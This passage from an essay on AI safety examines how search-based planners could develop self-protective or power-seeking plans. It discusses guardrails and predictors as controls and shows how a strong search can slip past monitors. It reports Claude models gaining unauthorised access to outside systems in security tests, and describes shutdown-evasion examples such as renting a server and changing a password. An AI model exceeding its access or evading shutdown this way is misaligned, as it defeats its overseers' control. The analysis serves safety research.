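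Others in the discussion answered that people could do that, and could train the system on each step separately. Over a six-month project, a human might review an hour of work at a time and rate how sensible it looked. A system trained this way gets no reward for the result in month six, so it has less reason to protect that result. The method probably reduces performance, because the human will reject good moves whose purpose isn't obvious, but nobody in the discussion could say by how much.

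Steven Byrnes, who later reviewed Soares's essay, accepted the connection but listed three ways to avoid the problem. The system could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aim when the two conflict. Its desires could be designed not to extend to new situations where turning on people would benefit it, which Byrnes considers sound in principle but doubts in practice. Or people could decline to build systems that pursue long projects on their own, despite the commercial pressure to do so. For a search-based planner, integrity would have to be a term in the objective or a limit on the plans it may choose.

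### Danger in the list of plans

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the danger arises before any system chooses a plan. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, paraphrases a conversation in which Wentworth imagines ranking all possible plans for curing cancer by how likely they are to work. He claims that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most of those do so in ways hostile to human values. If so, an honest machine that only prints plans on request, known as an oracle, would tend to print dangerous ones.

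Wentworth's reason is that a strategy of getting what you need and pushing on has a short description, while human values have a long and complicated one. Suppose respecting those values means meeting 20 separate requirements, and a working plan has a 50% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Then only about one working plan in a million meets them all. A person reading one plan a minute, day and night, would need about two years to read a million.

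Wentworth's list doesn't depend on a stored drive, which makes his claim the most direct application of the idea of search-derived behaviour. The claim also shares a weakness with the counting arguments, because a planner doesn't draw plans at random. It ranks them, and the plans that matter are the ones that rank first. For example, there are countless harmful ways to get a cup of coffee, but nearly all of them take longer than walking to the kitchen.

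Whether a planner takes drastic measures depends on how it scores plans and how hard the task is. Suppose the direct route to the coffee works 99% of the time, and taking control of the building first raises this to 99.5%. A planner that ranks plans only by their chance of success takes over the building. A planner that accepts the shortest plan with at least a 95% chance takes the direct route. But for a disease that nobody knows how to cure, the best ordinary plan may have a 5% chance. If the planner still requires 95%, the rule that was harmless for coffee now pushes the search towards drastic plans. So Wentworth has a good case that difficulty matters, at least for planners that require a high chance of success.

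### Ngo's substitution

In a comment on Raemon's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks and asking whether it still worked. The tasks included winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. Ngo thought the argument clearly failed for chess and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it worked for taking over the galaxy. He then asked what makes curing cancer more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

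People need a lot of initiative to cure a disease, but Ngo pointed out that human brains are badly suited to abstract thinking, which is why machines beat us at chess so easily. Machines might also become better than us at medicine while being less inclined than we are to pursue goals in the world.

Some replies defended the argument even for chess. One commenter imagined an oracle that looks for the plan most likely to beat the grandmaster. It might advise the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, because the grandmaster had an affair there and would lose the game to keep it secret. Ngo agreed that such systems would do the tasks better, but he argued that they aren't necessary for doing the tasks very well. He wanted to know how agentic the first system to manage each task would be.

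Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the line between safe and unsafe tasks should fall at any particular level of difficulty, rather than at tasks half or ten times as hard.

How isolated a task is from the rest of the world can explain more about a search-based planner's behaviour than how difficult the task is. The Madrid plan is available only to a planner whose world model includes the grandmaster's private life and whose actions include conversation. A chess engine has neither and still wins. Chess is very hard for people, but a planner can excel at it by modelling only the 64 squares, whereas a planner taking over the galaxy would need to model its inhabitants.

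Curing cancer lies somewhere in between, and people can divide it into smaller tasks. A planner that searches over molecules, using a model of how they bind to proteins, could design a drug without modelling regulators or competitors, though it would have to model them if it also had to raise the money, recruit the patients and win approval. So a hard real-world task doesn't always need one search over a model of the whole world. When the task is divided, though, people have to do the work between the parts, and a company in a hurry may prefer a system that does everything.

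### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

One task on Ngo's list, proving the Riemann hypothesis, is now done. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians use it to estimate how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two separate checking programs accepted it without errors.

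People who study AI risk had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example for decades. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, which may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which someone asks an AI for a proof and it converts the solar system into computing hardware. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Bostrom told a version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The imagined AI could gather resources entirely because its search finds that more computing makes a proof more likely, without any desire for matter or power.

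In a 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, Ngo argued that a system could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the real world (Ngo and Yudkowsky). Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much proving theorems has in common with handling tools and people. He compared hoping for a system that can only do mathematics to hoping for one that can drive red cars but not blue ones. But he allowed that a "shallow mind", with a wide memory for patterns of proof and a very deep search, might prove a theorem only mildly out of human reach.

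*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration that produced the proof. He says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The main steps took about six weeks. In an earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a smaller new result. It then offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

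Nobody has reported that Claude tried to seize computing power while working on the proof. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, finds this encouraging. He describes Claude as reliable enough to work unsupervised on someone's computer for weeks, and thinks it is lucky that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Snider is judging how the present system behaved and Yudkowsky is predicting what later ones will be able to do.

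Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis was right, because the first AI system to help prove it did so without the catastrophe. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't make a task dangerous. The work took weeks and involved many obstacles, so it also counts against the strong form of Soares's claim, if "wanting" is meant to include the dangerous kind.

The episode tells us much less about work involving companies or cancer. A computer can check a proof line by line, and no step in a proof requires a stranger's money or consent. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of skill doesn't carry over to practical tasks such as planning a wedding. The episode also didn't test the old scenario, in which a machine maximises its chance of finding a proof and has a model that includes the solar system, because Claude isn't that kind of planner and a mathematician was directing it.

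### Language-model agents

Claude models behaved worse in some security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which they gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as the underlying problems. This behaviour doesn't require a drive for power, so it looks like the search-derived pattern. But unlike a tree-search planner, a language-model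 agent is given its instructions as text rather than as a formula to maximise, and it has no separate world model with which to score thousands of simulated futures before each action. It produces its reasoning and actions piece by piece, with tendencies that come from human writing and from rewards during training. We can't tell from the incidents whether the models' persistence was a plan worked out for the occasion or a habit that training rewarded.

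### Looking for plans instead of drives

Self-protection that arises from search requires a world model that covers shutdown and an action that affects it. Both leave traces, so researchers who look inside a planner can look for them as well as for drives. Work on Sokoban agents showed that plan steps can also be read from some networks. A team could therefore check what the world model covers and watch for plans that involve the operators.

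These checks have to continue after deployment, because a learned model can come to represent the off switch after a week of ordinary experience. As with drives, failing to find something in the model doesn't prove it is absent.

If a planner writes out its plans, people can read them before they are carried out. In the conversation with Wentworth, Raemon raised two doubts: reviewers may fail to recognise a harmful plan, and they may have to read a great many plans before reaching a good one. These problems make each other worse, because even reviewers who catch 99% of harmful plans and approve every harmless one become more likely to approve a harmful plan as they read more of them.

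| Harmless share of the proposed plans | Harmful share of the approved plans |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The same careful reviewers protect fairly well in the first row and hardly at all in the last. Whether inspection works therefore depends on what plans the planner usually proposes, which Wentworth and Ngo disagree about. Raemon also worried that training an oracle to produce plans that look reasonable could yield plans that only look reasonable.

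Reviewing actions one at a time avoids having to check a plan with a million possible endings, but it can miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, renting a server, copying a file to it and changing a password are each routine, but together they might keep a system running after its operators try to switch it off.

### Shorter horizons and fewer actions

A planner that can't see far ahead gains little from preparation, but the coffee robot example showed that a short horizon may only delay self-protection if the planner searches again after every step. An evaluation function can also lead a planner to prepare for outcomes beyond its search horizon. Suppose a planner looks two steps ahead and scores the resulting positions with a network trained on complete, year-long projects. If systems that controlled their own power supply tended to finish those projects, the network may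 score positions with that control highly. The planner will then choose actions that lead to them, and by the earlier definition it now has a represented subgoal.

A limit on the planner's horizon also has to apply to the training of its evaluation function. Such a limit makes the planner useless for the long projects that motivated the argument.

Chess engines are safe because their available actions are restricted, and this approach works well wherever a task allows it. A planner that can only choose which molecule to test next can't lock a door. The protection weakens quickly once the actions include language, because a system that can send messages can, in effect, take any action it can persuade a reader to take. When Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems was safer than achieving outcomes in the world, Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world. That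 is true even of a chess move, but a chess engine's world model leaves those effects out. Limits on actions are therefore most dependable when combined with a narrow world model.

### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun's design, which he calls objective-driven AI, keeps the search and changes what it maximises. In 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as two guardrails that such systems should have, alongside many simpler ones such as not running people over. His 2026 lecture, mentioned earlier, presents the same structure. With costs in place of rewards, the planner chooses the actions that minimise something like

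$$C(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i \lambda_i\, G_i(s_t)$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state the world model predicts at step *t*, and *T* is the last step. *C* measures how far the final state is from completing the task. Each *G<sub>i</sub>* measures how badly a state violates one guardrail, and λ<sub>*i*</sub> is that guardrail's weight.

The guardrails suit search-derived behaviour because they apply whether or not the system has a drive. They cover every plan that the search scores, including plans nobody thought of in advance, and they don't depend on a trained habit carrying over to a new situation.

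The weakness is in *G*, because programmers can measure the distance between a robot arm and a person but have no comparable measure of submission. If a network learns to estimate it, the search will look for plans that the network misjudges. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000, independently for each plan. If the search considers ten harmful plans that would otherwise beat the best harmless one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. If it considers 5,000, the chance is over 99%. The same guardrail gets less reliable as the search gets more powerful, much as stronger attackers kept finding new ways past KataGo's defences.

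The guardrails also depend on the world model because they score predicted states. If the model leaves out a person behind a door, they won't penalise a plan for injuring that person. LeCun's expectation that engineers will fix such gaps as they appear is plausible for a household robot that makes small mistakes, but less plausible for a planner that could better achieve its objective by preventing the fix.

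### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, another participant in that debate, would leave out the planner. In 2025 he and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The system has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second part that answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. It is meant to have no objective about the state of the world and to take no actions. Training rewards accuracy, and the system's answers should not depend on the effects they will have.

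This removes the final objective from which search-derived behaviour comes, but an objective is easy to put back. Someone could ask such a system how likely the coffee is to arrive if the robot goes straight, and how likely if it presses the button first. The correct answers are 0.904 and 0.980. A program of a few lines that requests both predictions and carries out the action with the higher number recreates the coffee robot. The combined system still disables the human, even though the predictions are accurate.

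Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor to check other systems' actions instead. The predictor estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the agent may proceed only if that probability is below a threshold. In the button example, the predictor would estimate the probability that someone gets hurt, and that probability would be too high for the robot to proceed.

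Under the proposal, the predictor should consider several theories at once. Suppose two theories with a combined probability of 90% predict no harm from an action, while a third, with a probability of 10%, predicts harm half the time. A system that used only the most probable theory would report no risk. Weighting each theory's prediction by its probability gives a 5% risk of harm, which is enough to block the action if the threshold is 1%. This offers some defence against a planner that searches for the guard's mistakes, because a plan now has to look harmless under every theory to which the guard gives significant probability.

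The defence fails if none of the theories includes the harm, and a strict threshold will also block a lot of useful work. A company under pressure to finish that work can raise the threshold or connect the predictor directly to a planner without the guard.
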